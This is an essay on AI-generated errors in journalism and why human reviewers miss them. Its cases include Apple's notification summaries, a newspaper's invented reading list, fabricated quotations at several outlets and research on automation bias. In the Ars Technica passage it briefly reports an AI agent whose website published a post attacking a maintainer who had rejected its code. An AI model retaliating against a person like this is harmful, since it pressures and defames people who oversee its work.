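Apple first put the remaining summaries in italics. When news summaries came back, they also carried the words "Summarized by Apple Intelligence", which 9to5Mac's *Here’s what Apple Intelligence summarized news notifications look like on iOS 26* describes as a permanent subtitle. Italics alone mean little to readers who haven't learned what they stand for, but the subtitle makes it clear that the BBC didn't write the line. That deals with a large part of the BBC's complaint. It doesn't, however, correct errors such as the false claim about Nadal, or show readers which of the three items is false.

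The warnings are more explicit about errors. iDownloadBlog's *Apple has temporarily disabled notification summaries for news and entertainment* records that the one in iOS 18.3 said the feature would "occasionally make mistakes that could misrepresent the meaning of the original notification". The iOS 26 warning for news summaries appears in red. Both appear when somebody sets up the feature, which may be months before a false headline arrives. They help people decide whether to use summaries, but don't show whether a particular summary is accurate. Pixel Envy's *Apple Intelligence News Summaries Are Back in the Fourth Beta Builds* points out that the only way to be sure is to read the original.

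Users could turn the summaries off from the start, but accounts differ on whether they were on by default. Reilly called the feature opt-in in *Apple urged to remove new AI feature after falsely summarizing news reports*, while MacRumors said it was on by default in *Apple Faces Criticism Over AI-Generated News Headline Summaries*. Both can be right if users chose to turn on Apple Intelligence and the summaries came with it. iOS 26 added a separate choice for news and entertainment apps, and a one-time prompt on the first news summary that offers to turn summaries off for that app.

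The switch protects the readers who use it, and they are probably the ones who already distrusted the summaries. It does much less for the BBC, which could not turn off the summaries itself and whose reputation also depends on what readers who leave them on see.

Of these measures, only suspension stopped false news summaries altogether, and only on phones with the new software. Apple released it first in a test version, so other users had to wait for the finished update. iDrop News' *Apple Shuts Down AI News Summaries in Third iOS 18.3 Beta* noted that the suspension also covered Disney+ and GarageBand, Apple's music-making app, because Apple had switched off summaries for the whole app category. A phone could still summarise a headline that a friend had forwarded in a message.

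Willison drew the stricter lesson that nobody should leave headline summaries to a language model without human review. Such review would be hard to apply to a feature that writes a different line on each phone. Mantia's proposal that Apple show only the first words of each headline would be easier to carry out. A cut headline can still mislead by omission, but it can't include a name or verb the publisher didn't write, and readers can see that it's incomplete.

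### How the summaries work now

In current iOS, the phone still rewrites a stack of news alerts as one italic line with Apple's label, and the red warning was still in place in August 2026. But in June 2026 Apple introduced a third generation of its models, built in collaboration with Google, including two that run on the device. One has 3 billion parameters, like its predecessor. The other has 20 billion but uses only 1 to 4 billion at a time, which lets it run on Apple's more powerful devices. Apple released them to the public in September with iOS 27.

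Apple's human graders preferred the new 3-billion-parameter model's answers on 45.6 per cent of general text prompts and the 2025 model's on 23.3 per cent, with no preference on the other 31.1 per cent. This is good evidence that the model improved, and truthfulness was one of the grading criteria. But Apple's published results don't show how often news summaries change the meaning of an alert.

The other evidence is anecdotal. In October 2025, a month after the public return of news summaries, 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 brought back a controversial AI feature, here’s what’s new* found no reports of new controversies, although far more people had phones that could run the feature. Its writer, Ryan Christoffel, had noticed about one inaccurate summary a week across all apps in iOS 18, but could recall none in the months since news summaries had returned. If errors had continued at random at the old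 rate, the probability of going even eight weeks without one would have been e^−8, or about 1 in 3,000.

The difference on Christoffel's phone is therefore unlikely to be luck. But Christoffel could count an error only if the summary looked wrong or opening the alert exposed it, and "Netanyahu arrested" doesn't look wrong. A TechRadar reviewer thought, in *I’ve disabled this iOS 26 Apple Intelligence feature*, that notification summaries had improved but still weren't ready. During the test period, heise online reported that a summary of alerts from Apple's own news app included "smell and age intelligence", which was meaningless rather than false.

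The summaries have probably become more accurate, but nobody outside Apple can say by how much. The lack of new scandals is limited evidence of improvement, because the earlier errors became public only when someone recognised one and posted it.

### Apple's deals with publishers for Siri AI

Apple has since begun to pay publishers for news in another product. Siri AI, a new version of its voice assistant, came out on 14 September 2026 and answers questions with information from the web. On 30 November Apple announced partnerships that bring publishers' current and past reporting into those answers. The partners include the BBC, The Washington Post, the Associated Press, The Guardian and the Los Angeles Times.

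Apple did not publish the terms. In August, MacRumors (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Apple was proposing multiyear deals that would pay publishers when Siri used their content, instead of the usual fixed fees. The budget under discussion was at least $100 million.

This puts the BBC in a better position than it was in in December 2024. It has agreed to take part and, if the report is right, gets paid. Siri can also draw on full reporting instead of a dozen words from an alert, which removes one cause of the earlier errors. Apple says answers include links to their sources, so readers should be able to check them. But in its announcement, Apple mentions no way for publishers to preview answers or have wrong ones corrected, and it promises more accurate answers without giving accuracy figures.

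The links did not work well in an early test. On the day of the announcement, Scire (2026), in *Apple will pay publishers to feature news in Siri AI answers*, asked Siri AI for the day's news, the weekend's news and news around Boston. Scire thought it answered "reasonably well", but for Boston it linked to the homepages of The Boston Globe and two local broadcasters, where a reader would have had to search for the stories. For the day's news, it named five stories and gave two links, to a USA Today Co. article on Yahoo and a roundup by a site called DailyAI. It gave no source for what it presented as the weekend's top three stories, and the only links in that answer went to a South African site and a press release about supply chains, both on other subjects.

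Shah (2026) concluded in *Apple Is Paying Publishers to Power Siri's News Answers* that publishers might be paid but not cited, though Shah allowed that this could be a bug. Three questions on launch day can't establish how often this happens. Without links, readers also can't tell whether the uncited answers used the partners' reporting. But if Apple pays by use, it has to record when an answer draws on the BBC's reporting to work out what it owes the BBC, and it could use the same record to show readers a link.

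## What happens when no editor reads the text first?

No editor could have read Apple's summaries in advance, because each phone generated its own. The Chicago Sun-Times had plenty of time to read the 64-page supplement it printed in May 2025, but nobody at the paper reviewed it, and most of the books on its summer reading list were made up. Other publishers have let software post stories to their sites or have put invented names on AI-written articles. An editor needed some knowledge of finance to catch CNET's errors, but many of the errors below were so obvious that anyone could have found them in a minute.

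### A reading list with ten false books

The supplement, "Heat Index: Your Guide to the Best of Summer", was light reading, with recipes, smartphone advice and instructions for hammocks. The Philadelphia Inquirer published it on 15 May and the Sun-Times three days later.

The *Chicago Sun-Times* printed a summer reading list of fifteen books. The first was "Tidewater Dreams", supposedly a climate novel by Isabel Allende, a real author who never wrote it. Min Jin Lee had supposedly written a new novel about Seoul's underground economy, and Andy Weir a thriller about an AI that secretly influences world events. On 20 May, 404 Media's *Chicago Sun-Times Prints AI-Generated Summer Reading List With Books That Don't Exist* reported that the writer had admitted using AI for part of the list.

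Axios' *Sun-Times fallout* (2025) found that the first real book on the list was the eleventh, Françoise Sagan's "Bonjour Tristesse". Melissa Bell, chief executive of Chicago Public Media, the nonprofit that owns the Sun-Times, said in an apology quoted by Belshaw in *It's so emblematic of the moment we're in* that ten of the fifteen entries were false. The first ten books must therefore have been false and the last five real.

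Sagan's book came out in 1954 and people have written about it ever since, so its title and author will appear together many times in a language model's training data. That may explain why a model would get a book like hers right. The training data may contain nothing about a novel due out in 2025. If someone asks for one anyway, the model is likely to produce a famous name and a plausible plot.

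Telander's *What the Sun-Times' AI blunder says about the future of journalism* also mentions phony sources, experts and quotes in parts of the section other than the list.

### What each person assumed about the others

The list came from Marco Buscaglia, a freelancer in Chicago. In a statement quoted by PEN America, he said that he uses AI for background and tries to vet the results, but that this time he "missed this content entirely and the story ran as is". He had many pages to fill, since the supplement promised 303 things to do, taste and try. Miller (2025), in *The Atlantic takes a look at the Sun-Times AI fiasco*, quotes an interview in which Buscaglia said that people who want so much content "know that I can't write 48 stories". The workload may explain why he used AI, but it is a weaker explanation for not checking fifteen titles, which would have taken about ten minutes. He told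 404 Media that he had no excuse.

Buscaglia's work went to King Features, a content supplier owned by Hearst. King Features said it had a strict policy against creating content with AI and that he had not disclosed his use of it. Such a policy protects buyers only if writers follow it or someone checks their work. Bauder (2025) noted in *Newspaper fires writer who used AI to create a summer reading list* that it was unclear who at King Features was responsible for editing the material. The company's chief executive later declined to comment, so it still isn't known whether an editor there read the list.

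The Sun-Times circulation department made the deal with King Features. Ragan's *Chicago Sun-Times learns artificial intelligence the hard way* reports that the department wanted to save money and trusted King Features to edit as rigorously as the paper's owner, Chicago Public Media, would. Victor Lim, a spokesman for Chicago Public Media, confirmed in 404 Media's *Viral AI-Generated Summer Guide Printed by Chicago Sun-Times Was Made by Magazine* that nobody there had reviewed the section. He said the company had not reviewed King Features inserts in the past because they came from a newspaper publisher, and "we falsely made the assumption there would be an editorial process".

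Bell was the last person who could have asked about editing. When she took over in September 2024, her staff asked whether to keep publishing these supplements, and she quickly approved them, later explaining, "Let's not sacrifice any revenue." Telander, a columnist who left the Sun-Times in a round of buyouts a month before the scandal, reads this more harshly than her words support, as meaning that fact-checking wasn't worth the bother when there was money to be made. Bell was continuing an existing practice, and there is no sign that anyone had suggested checking the supplements. But she did list her approval among five human mistakes that led to the scandal.

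Everyone who handled the reading list after Buscaglia assumed someone else had checked it. Buscaglia told NPR that the papers "trust that the content they purchase is accurate" (WBHM, *How an AI-generated summer reading list got published in major newspapers*). The newsrooms weren't involved. Lisa Hughes, the Inquirer's publisher, said its newsroom had no part in producing the section.

### Was it reasonable to trust the supplier?

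News organisations often publish text they haven't edited. For example, *French press body asks competition watchdog to take action over Google AI* (2026) is a story from the news agency Reuters that ran in Business Standard, an Indian newspaper. A note under it says that Business Standard's staff may have reworked only the headline and picture and that the rest came automatically from a feed. Few people would call this reckless, because Reuters has its own editors.

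The Sun-Times and the Inquirer had less reason to trust King Features with facts. The Inquirer had bought comics, puzzles and other material from the company for more than 40 years, but a good record with puzzles was poor evidence of how the company checked a reading list. The Sun-Times had also had trouble with bought text before. In 2012, it and the Chicago Tribune stopped using Journatic, a supplier accused of plagiarism and fake bylines, according to Axios.

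The staff cuts that are often blamed explain why the Sun-Times was buying filler, but not why nobody read it. The paper had just cut its editorial staff by 20 per cent, and Telander argues that in earlier days its own employees would have produced such a section. But the inserts had gone unreviewed since before the cuts.

Reading it properly would have cost very little. An editor who looked up only the first title would have found the problem. One who picked a title at random had a 2 in 3 chance of hitting a false one. With two titles, the chance of finding at least one rises to about 90 per cent, and with three to about 98 per cent:

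1 − (5/15 × 4/14 × 3/13) ≈ 0.98

Spot checks work this well only when a text contains many errors. If only one of the fifteen books had been invented, checking three would have had a 20 per cent chance of finding it. Invented experts are also harder to identify than invented novels, because many real people have no online presence.

King Features ended its relationship with Buscaglia, and both papers removed the supplement from their digital editions. Tobitt reports that the Inquirer's editor, Gabriel Escobar, called the use of AI a "serious breach" and said the paper was looking for better ways to vet supplements. The Sun-Times went further and now requires licensed content to name its source and look different from the newsroom's own work. A new standards team also reviews that content with editors. Of these measures, only the review would have caught the false books. The other rules make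 clear to readers where a text came from, which the supplement's cover had not done.

It's unclear how many papers the supplement reached. King Features said that a "handful" of publishers had acquired it, but that only the Sun-Times and the Inquirer had used it. Both can be true if the others hadn't printed it yet, in which case the exposure of its errors may have stopped them from printing it.

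### Gannett's high school sports reports

Gannett, the largest newspaper company in the United States, bought software called Lede AI to write reports of high school games. Several of its papers began publishing these reports in August 2023.

Despite its name, Lede AI used template automation, not a language model. Its co-founder, Jay Allred, explained the process in On the Media's *The Story Behind Gannett's AI Debacle*. The software takes results from ScoreStream, a service whose scores often come from fans. It identifies the kind of game, such as a blowout or a fourth-quarter comeback, and fills in a template that people wrote for that kind of game.

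The Columbus Dispatch, an Ohio paper, published a report on a boys' soccer game that Worthington Christian won 2-1. Its opening sentence had the labels WINNING_TEAM_MASCOT and LOSING_TEAM_MASCOT where the teams' mascots should have been. KSL's *Gannett to pause AI experiment after botched high school sports articles* also describes reports that gave the game's date several times in a few paragraphs, or in which one team "took victory away from" another. The most ridiculed phrase was "close encounter of the athletic kind".

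These faults had different causes. Allred blamed the missing mascots on bugs in code that his company had written specially for Gannett. The same code also produced reports with two opening paragraphs that gave the same facts in slightly different words. But a person had written the "close encounter" line, and it had been in the database for years. The interviewer, Micah Loewinger, found this phrase or a similar one in more than 140 articles from that year on Richland Source, the Ohio news site that Allred runs.

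Allred said that one person writes every word in the database and two others check it, but they probably checked the templates and not the stories as readers would see them. A joke about a close encounter is harmless in one match report but absurd in hundreds, and someone who sees the template only once won't notice the repetition.

We know less than some of the coverage implied about whether anyone at Gannett read the reports before publication. Awful Announcing quotes Lede AI's website, which advertised that the software automatically publishes briefs to a customer's site. But the Dispatch's ethical principles required staff to verify AI-generated content before using it. Gannett did not answer when Axios asked whether anyone in the newsroom had reviewed the reports. Probably nobody did, since an editor who saw the double brackets would be unlikely to approve the story.

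Software could have caught the worst errors without an editor. A rule that held back any story containing double square brackets would have stopped the mascot error, and a program could have checked whether the first two paragraphs of each report repeated the same facts. The awkward phrases were a matter of taste, so they were more a job for an editor.

Gannett paused the reports in all its local markets within about two weeks. The Dispatch corrected several of them and added a note about "errors in coding, programming or style". The note doesn't mention wrong scores, but that is only weak evidence that the scores were right, because a wrong score in a small school's soccer game would not have spread across social media as the missing mascots did.

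There is a decent argument for publishing such reports with little or no review. Richland Source has about ten journalists, one of them a full-time sports reporter, and more than 20 high schools to cover. The software gives some schools a short report where they would otherwise get none, and a clumsy one does little harm. At Richland Source, the editor on duty can also phone a coach and add to the software's brief. Gannett's papers had fewer people to do this after the company laid off 6 per cent of its news division the previous December.

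Allred acknowledged that the argument depends on the subject, and said the reports could have done real harm if they had been about arrests. Publishing the wrong name in a crime report falsely implicates someone, which is worse than the embarrassment of a missing name in a soccer report. Loewinger pointed out that automation also turns one small mistake into 150. With template software, the owner can at least fix the mistake in one place. Allred's company removed the mocked phrases from the database so that the software could no longer use them. A publisher can't delete a fabrication from a language model this way, because the model generates each sentence anew.

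### Articles by invented authors in Belgium

In the summer of 2025, fact-checkers at VRT NWS, the Flemish public broadcaster's news service, investigated the Belgian website of the fashion magazine Elle. More than half of the articles published there over three months were wholly or partly AI-generated, according to The Brussels Times' *Flemish broadcaster discovers massive AI use in popular magazines*. They carried the names of two writers, Marta Peeters and Sophie Vermeulen, who did not exist. Marie Claire, Psychologies and other magazines from the same publisher, Ventures Media, had done the same. journalist.be's *De impact van generatieve AI op het journalistieke beroep* (2025), a report on AI and journalism, puts the number of AI-generated articles in the hundreds.

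The journalists found the authors' photos in a database of AI-generated faces. Archived pages showed that one author had previously appeared with the same face under a different name. At Psychologies, 44 of the 46 articles published online in June, about three every two days, were attributed to Femke, who was presented as a psychologist and referred to "my practice". EBU's *Fact-Check Dispatch* quotes the chairman of Belgium's Psychologists' Commission, who pointed out that psychologist is a protected title and called the case "legally and socially unacceptable".

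Ventures Media said the articles were a test. After VRT's questions, it removed the profiles and labelled the articles as made with the help of AI. At first it also said that the editorial team had proofread and edited the articles, but it later took that statement down. It may have done so because nobody had read the articles, or because editors had read only some of them. The published findings don't show why, and they concern the false authors rather than errors in the text.

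An editor's review would not have solved the main problem. In Chicago, the people who printed the list believed it was genuine. In Belgium, somebody had to choose the photos and write the biographies, so the false information about the authors was deliberate. Sports Illustrated had faced a similar scandal in 2023 over product reviews that were licensed from an outside company and ran under invented names.

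The invented authors also made errors harder to report. Vermeulen's email address didn't work, so readers who found a mistake could not write to the supposed author. Readers of Psychologies had reason to trust the advice more than an ordinary magazine article, because it seemed to come from someone who treated patients. The Flemish journalists' association allows AI but expects an editor-in-chief to take responsibility for the final text and journalists to be open about how they used AI. Ventures Media's magazines had not told their readers about their use of AI until VRT asked.

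### Google's summaries and the French complaint

Google has also shown readers AI-generated summaries of publishers' articles. In August 2026 the Alliance of General Information Press, which represents French newspapers and magazines, asked France's competition authority to act against the summaries.

In its complaint, the alliance objected that Google had introduced the summaries without consultation, prior authorisation or dedicated payment, according to the Reuters story in Business Standard. It also cited an estimate by Arcom, the French communications regulator, that AI-generated summaries had cut traffic to its members' sites by 33 to 38 per cent. Euronews' *Google AI summaries* (2026) reports that the alliance wants Google to keep the commitments it made in 2022 under a payment agreement with French publishers. The alliance also pointed to a decision that ordered Meta to resume talks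 with publishers and propose a payment plan.

The French publishers' demand for payment from Google doesn't depend on whether its summaries are accurate. An accurate summary could take more readers from a newspaper than a bad one, because fewer people would need to open the article. Paying the publishers also wouldn't prevent a summary from attributing a false statement to Le Monde. The BBC's complaint against Apple was about false headlines, and it would have stood even if Apple had been paying for the BBC's news.

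The two complaints are connected in practice. A publisher can ask for conditions, such as a quick way to have a wrong summary removed, only if its permission is required. The loss of traffic may also affect accuracy indirectly, because a reader who stops at the summary never compares it with the article. If Arcom's estimate is about right, publishers have lost roughly a third of the visits in which someone might have noticed a difference.

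### Two towns called Enfield

Some sites have no newsroom to read the text. In November 2026 London News North, one of a group of AI-generated local news sites, reported that a school in Enfield, north London, was becoming apartments for older people. The story appeared to come from Greenwich Time, a Connecticut newspaper, and to be about Enfield, Connecticut. *A group of AI-generated local news websites is confusing British and American* (Tameez, 2026) takes the example from a Press Gazette article about the sites, which mix up places that share a name.

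Comparing every sentence with the original article works well against fabrication, but a program that did this might have missed this error, because a school in Enfield really was becoming apartments. The program would also have had to check that the article was about the right Enfield. A resident of north London might have seen the mistake immediately or concluded that a local school had closed.

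Other sites publish too many articles for anyone to read carefully. The French journalist Jean-Marc Manach told The Media Online (2026) that he had seen one search-ranking specialist publish thousands of articles a day. A person reading 2,000 articles in an eight-hour day would have about 14 seconds for each. Some of the articles falsely accused French supermarkets of selling carcinogenic meat or rotten food washed in bleach. Manach said they reached more people than all the main French media companies, but he gave no figures in the interview.

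He had also seen human journalists repeat false stories from AI-generated sites in their articles. An invented story can therefore reach readers even through a publication that has editors, under a real reporter's name.

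## Why do people who review AI text miss its errors?

Nobody at the Sun-Times read the summer reading list before it went to print, and a minute with a search engine would have exposed its errors. In four cases from the first half of 2026, publishers did have rules requiring a person to check AI output, but false or muddled statements still appeared in The New York Times, the technology site Ars Technica, the Danish newspaper Berlingske and the Sacramento Bee in California. The statements read well, so a reviewer could have reread them several times without noticing anything wrong. To find the errors, somebody had to compare the text with the speech, blog post or interview it supposedly came from.

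### Summaries in quotation marks

On 14 April 2026, The New York Times published an article about Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, securing a majority government. The article quoted a March speech in which Pierre Poilievre, the Conservative leader, supposedly called members of his party who had joined Carney's Liberals "turncoats" and said they should resign that night and run in a by-election the next day. Poilievre never said this, as Cyca (2026) recounts in *The New York Times Got Caught Using AI Hallucinations in Its Reporting*.

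The Times explained the error in a statement to Cyca's magazine, The Walrus. Its Canada bureau chief, Matina Stevis-Gridneff, had used an AI tool to find Poilievre's most recent public remarks. The tool returned links to a video of a speech and what looked like transcribed quotations. The words the Times printed were actually the tool's summary of his comments.

Playing the video would have exposed the error, and the tool had supplied the link. But a false quotation takes longer to check than a true one, because a reporter can stop on hearing a true quotation and has to listen to the entire speech to be sure that Poilievre never said the words. A reporter on deadline who has skimmed half the video may be tempted to assume that the line comes later. Nothing shows that this happened at the Times. Its editor's note, which Willison (2026) reproduced, said only that the reporter "should have checked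 the accuracy of what the A.I. tool returned".

Checking whether the quotation fitted Poilievre's views would have been much quicker, but it probably wouldn't have caught the error. In the April speech that the Times quoted in its corrected article, he said that constituents should be able to petition to throw out a member who switches parties. In the false quotation, he told members to resign tonight. Both positions are hostile to the defectors, so an editor who knew Canadian politics well might have found the false version believable.

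The Times's policy requires editors to review any use of generative AI. In this case, the quotation marks made AI-generated text look like an ordinary quotation. Editors normally take quotation marks to mean that the reporter heard or read those exact words, and they have little reason to doubt this when the reporter is a bureau chief. Pixel Envy's *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre* reports that the quotation also ran on page A7 of the printed paper.

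Ars Technica had made nearly the same mistake two months earlier. On 13 February it published an article about Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of a popular Python plotting library. Shambaugh had rejected a code change from what he took to be an AI agent, and a post attacking him then appeared on the agent's website. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* reported that Ars had attributed sentences to Shambaugh's blog that weren't in it, including one about "the boundary between human intent and machine output".

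Benj Edwards, who co-wrote the article, took responsibility. He said he had been ill and rushing, and had accidentally used ChatGPT's paraphrase of the blog post instead of Shambaugh's words. The OECD's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI-Generated Fabricated Quotes Published* (2026) also lists an experimental tool based on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant.

In this case, anyone could have checked in seconds by searching the blog post for the sentence. Unlike playing a video, searching text shows that a sentence is missing as quickly as it finds one that is there.

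Both errors reached readers because somebody put quotation marks around a paraphrase. If Ars had written, without quotation marks, that Shambaugh expected it to become harder to tell human intent from machine output, a reviewer could have judged whether that was a fair account of his views by reading his post for its general meaning. But a quotation has to match the source word for word. Someone who reads for meaning will pass a fabricated quotation as long as it is plausible, and language models are very good at producing plausible text.

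Edwards was Ars Technica's senior AI reporter. In the site's *Editor's Note* (2026), editor-in-chief Ken Fisher pointed out that the site had for years covered the risks of relying too much on AI, and that its written policy reflected them. The policy already barred AI-generated material unless it was labelled and presented as a demonstration. So neither ignorance of fabrication nor the lack of a rule explains the error.

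### Three professors in Berlingske

In May 2026, the newspaper Berlingske published an article about a report from Denmark's Economic Council on whether it pays better to protect drinking water with purification technology or with a ban on spraying pesticides. *Berlingske-journalist suspendert etter funn av oppdiktede sitater* (Aarli-Grøndalen, 2026) reports that the newspaper later found invented quotations, passages and people in the article.

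The Berlingske article cited three professors. A journalist at another Danish newspaper, Information, looked for them and could not find two. The third was a real researcher, but he worked at Aalborg University, not the Technical University of Denmark as Berlingske had written, and he had never spoken to Berlingske. Checking the universities' staff directories would have exposed the problem.

Checking the article against the council's report would have been less decisive. B.T.'s *Berlingske-ansat vender tilbage til arbejde efter opdigtede citater* (2026) prints the wrong quotation from the report beside the correct one. Both say that purification would have to become much cheaper before it was preferable to a ban. But Berlingske's version left out the economists' warning that both of their estimates were uncertain, which turned a hedged finding into a firm one. A hurried editor might have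 assumed the quotation had only been shortened, and then trusted the rest of the article more because the quotation was almost right.

Berlingske's editor-in-chief, Tom Jensen, said the employee had used an internal AI tool against the paper's guidelines. The paper doesn't let AI write its articles, and it requires a journalist to work through whatever the tools produce. Jensen said the employee had plainly followed neither rule. But both rules depend on the person using the tool. If that person skips the work, the text looks the same to the next editor, who sees three named professors with titles and universities.

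### Four witnesses at the Sacramento Bee

The Bee's owner, McClatchy, has a tool called the Content Scaling Agent. It turns a reporter's finished story into versions for different audiences, and it runs on Anthropic's Claude, according to TheWrap's *‘More Stories, More Inventory’*. McClatchy told its journalists that the tool "does not add, change, or invent facts".

In April 2026 the Bee used it for a story on the sexual assault allegations against Eric Swalwell, a member of Congress who later resigned. CJR's *Erroneous AI* (2026) reports that one sentence conflated the experiences of different women who had accused him. The reporters who wrote the original story had reviewed the new version, as McClatchy's policy requires, but missed the error. Someone noticed it after publication, and the Bee removed the sentence without issuing a correction.

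McClatchy describes the problem differently. Greg Farmer, its executive vice president of local news, said that the journalists had reviewed the article and confirmed it was factual, and that an editor then changed it because it seemed unclear which of four anonymous witnesses had made a certain statement. If so, the sentence was ambiguous rather than false, but anyone who misread it would still have attributed one woman's statement to another. In either case, the reporters had approved a sentence that an editor soon thought worth changing.

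The reporters knew the story better than anyone and had their notes, which should have made them ideal reviewers, but knowing the story may have made the error harder to see. A reporter who remembers which woman said what can read a muddled sentence and mentally attach each statement to the right person, which a reader who has only the text can't do. This is a guess, since the reporters haven't described how they did the review, but the problem is familiar to people who have proofread their own writing.

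McClatchy's assurance may not have helped either, because a sentence can mix up two people without adding a new fact. Reporters who took the company at its word would have looked for awkward phrasing, or perhaps for a missing qualification. To catch such a mix-up, they had to do the tedious work of finding each claim in the original and checking who had made it.

CJR adds that the Bee's AI-produced evening roundups have mixed up the days of the week, which a calendar would settle.

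Sometimes a reviewer who checks AI text against the original story will miss an error because that story is out of date. Another McClatchy paper, the Idaho Statesman, ran an AI-compiled list that evidently treated a brewery called Clairvoyant as closed. The brewery had announced in January that it would close, but it struck a deal with its building's owner weeks later and said in February that it would stay open. The Stranger notes that the Statesman had accurately reported both announcements. A reviewer who compared the list with the January article would have found that they matched, and would have needed the February article or a phone call to find the error. Co-owner Mike Edmondson said that sales had since been down 20 to 50 per cent, depending on the month.

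### Experiments on checking a machine's work

Researchers have studied automation bias for decades, mostly in aviation and medicine, and distinguish two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person overlooks a problem because the machine didn't flag it. In a commission error, the person follows the machine when it is wrong, even though better evidence is available. The reporters at the Times and Ars made commission errors, since better evidence was available in a video and a blog post.

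In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Half of the doctors, chosen at random, received recommendations without planted errors. For the rest, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

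The doctors with sound recommendations scored 84.9 per cent on average, and those with the flawed ones scored 73.3 per cent. Only half of the cases contained errors, so if both groups did equally well on the others, the errors lowered scores on the affected cases by about 23 points. This happened even though the doctors had recently been taught to distrust the tool. They were also solving each case themselves, so they could compare the tool's recommendations with their own view, while an editor who receives a finished draft often has no independent view to compare it with.

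Experience helps reviewers catch an AI's errors, but even experts miss many. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious 50 breast scans looked, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had made 12 of the suggestions wrong. Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category for about 80 per cent of scans when the suggestion was right and about 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were about 82 and 45 per cent, so they still chose the wrong category more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

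Fact-checking experiments are closer to newsroom work. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si et al., 2024), 80 paid online workers judged whether claims were true. Some read a language model's explanation, while others read passages retrieved by a search system. The explanations were faster to use and led to about the same accuracy overall, but when an explanation was wrong, people tended to judge the claim wrongly too. This is a good reason not to ask a chatbot whether its own quotation is genuine, since a confident explanation may feel like a second source even though it comes from the same system that made the mistake.

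People evidently notice when a text is badly wrong, but a few small changes to a mostly accurate text are harder to spot. In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar and colleagues (2024) showed 419 people genuine answers and altered ones with either minor or major fabrications. On average, people rated the genuine answers as most truthful, those with minor fabrications as less truthful, and those with major fabrications as least truthful. Most of the newsroom errors above were of the kind that is harder to spot. The false Poilievre quotation, for example, appeared in an article that was otherwise about a real election result and a real dispute over party-switching.

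A publisher might respond by adding a second reviewer. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and colleagues compared people who worked alone on a simulated flight with people who worked in pairs. The pairs were just as likely to miss events that the automation failed to report, and just as likely to follow its wrong instructions. Training people about automation bias made them less likely to follow wrong instructions, but no less likely to miss unreported events. Two people watching the same screen have the same information, so a second editor could still help by opening the source. One who only reads the same draft may add little.

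The participants in these experiments were doctors, online workers and people at a flight simulator. Newsroom editors may do better, because doubting what they read is part of their job, or worse, because they handle so many texts. The exact percentages therefore may not apply to them. The direction of the effect is more likely to hold, because it appears across such different people and tasks.

### The arithmetic of review

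How many errors a publisher lets through depends on three quantities:

errors published = items × error rate × (1 − share caught)

In a hypothetical example, 50 of 1,000 AI-drafted items (5 per cent) contain an error. If reviewers catch 80 per cent of the faulty items, they stop 40 and publish 10.

Reviewers who have less time will catch less. Suppose that they catch 80 per cent when they spend ten minutes on each item, and that every further minute gives them the same chance of finding an error they haven't found yet. The share they miss after t minutes is then 0.2^(t/10). Halving the time doesn't halve the share they catch, but it more than doubles the number of errors published:

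| Minutes per item | Share of errors caught | Errors published per 1,000 items | Total reviewing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 96% | 2 | 333 hours |
| 10 | 80% | 10 | 167 hours |
| 5 | 55% | 22 | 83 hours |
| 2.5 | 33% | 33 | 42 hours |

Higher volume makes this worse. If the publisher doubles its output to 2,000 items without hiring anyone, its reviewers have five minutes for each. They now miss about 45 of the 100 faulty items, so the number of published errors is about four and a half times what it was before.

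McClatchy's staff and management disagree about how their tool affects these numbers. CapRadio (2026) quotes Ariane Lange, vice chair of the Bee's union, as saying that the company designed it to increase the volume of content. A labour negotiator for McClatchy wrote that it lets journalists spend more time on original reporting instead of making alternate versions by hand. The tool could both increase output and save writing time, but somebody has to review every new version, and CJR suggests that this extra work may be why the reporters missed the Swalwell sentence. McClatchy could give reporters enough time for this review, but then, as at CNET, checking would use up some of the time the tool saves.

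The table is too optimistic in one respect, because it is based on the assumption that longer review makes all errors equally easy to find. Suppose that careful reading is enough to find 40 of the 50 errors, but the other 10 can be found only by opening the source. Reviewers who read every item carefully but never open a source will also catch 80 per cent. They will still publish the other 10 errors whether they spend twenty minutes or an hour on each item. The invented Shambaugh quotation was an error of this second kind, for which a ten-second search is more useful than any amount of rereading.

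A more accurate tool helps, but perhaps less than expected. If the error rate drops from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, the 1,000 items contain only 10 errors, and reviewers who still catch 80 per cent of them publish 2. But people get worse at finding things that they rarely encounter. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for a tool, such as a hammer, in cluttered pictures. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only one picture in a hundred did. Editing is a different task, so the 30 per cent figure shouldn't be used to calculate how many errors newspapers miss. But if something similar happens to editors and they catch only half of the errors, they will publish 5 rather than 2.

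That is still half as many as before. In this example, the better tool could not leave readers with more errors than the old one at the same volume, because only 10 would get through even if reviewers caught nothing. But the benefit disappears if the publisher responds to the improvement by expanding enough. At 5 published errors per 1,000 items, 2,000 items would again contain 10 errors.

Publishers rarely release real figures for this. Bloomberg, which puts AI summaries on its news stories, said that 99 per cent of them met its editorial standards, according to The Washington Times (2025). The remaining 1 per cent would be 10 in every 1,000, coincidentally the same as in the example, but it can include faults other than false statements. Bloomberg removed one summary about tariffs because it lacked an attribution and another because of an unspecified "inaccuracy". A summary about the sale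 of steel mills wrongly said that the United Steelworkers union opposed the owner's plans. The 99 per cent would also include any summaries with errors that Bloomberg's journalists missed.

### Were these just careless people?

Some evidence supports this explanation. Edwards admitted that he was rushing, the Times said that its reporter should have checked, and Jensen said that Berlingske's journalist had broken the rules. Later checks found no wider pattern. An outside consultant examined the Berlingske journalist's other articles since the start of the year and found small errors in four, none related to AI. Fisher said that Ars had reviewed recent work and found no further problems, and that the case appeared to be isolated.

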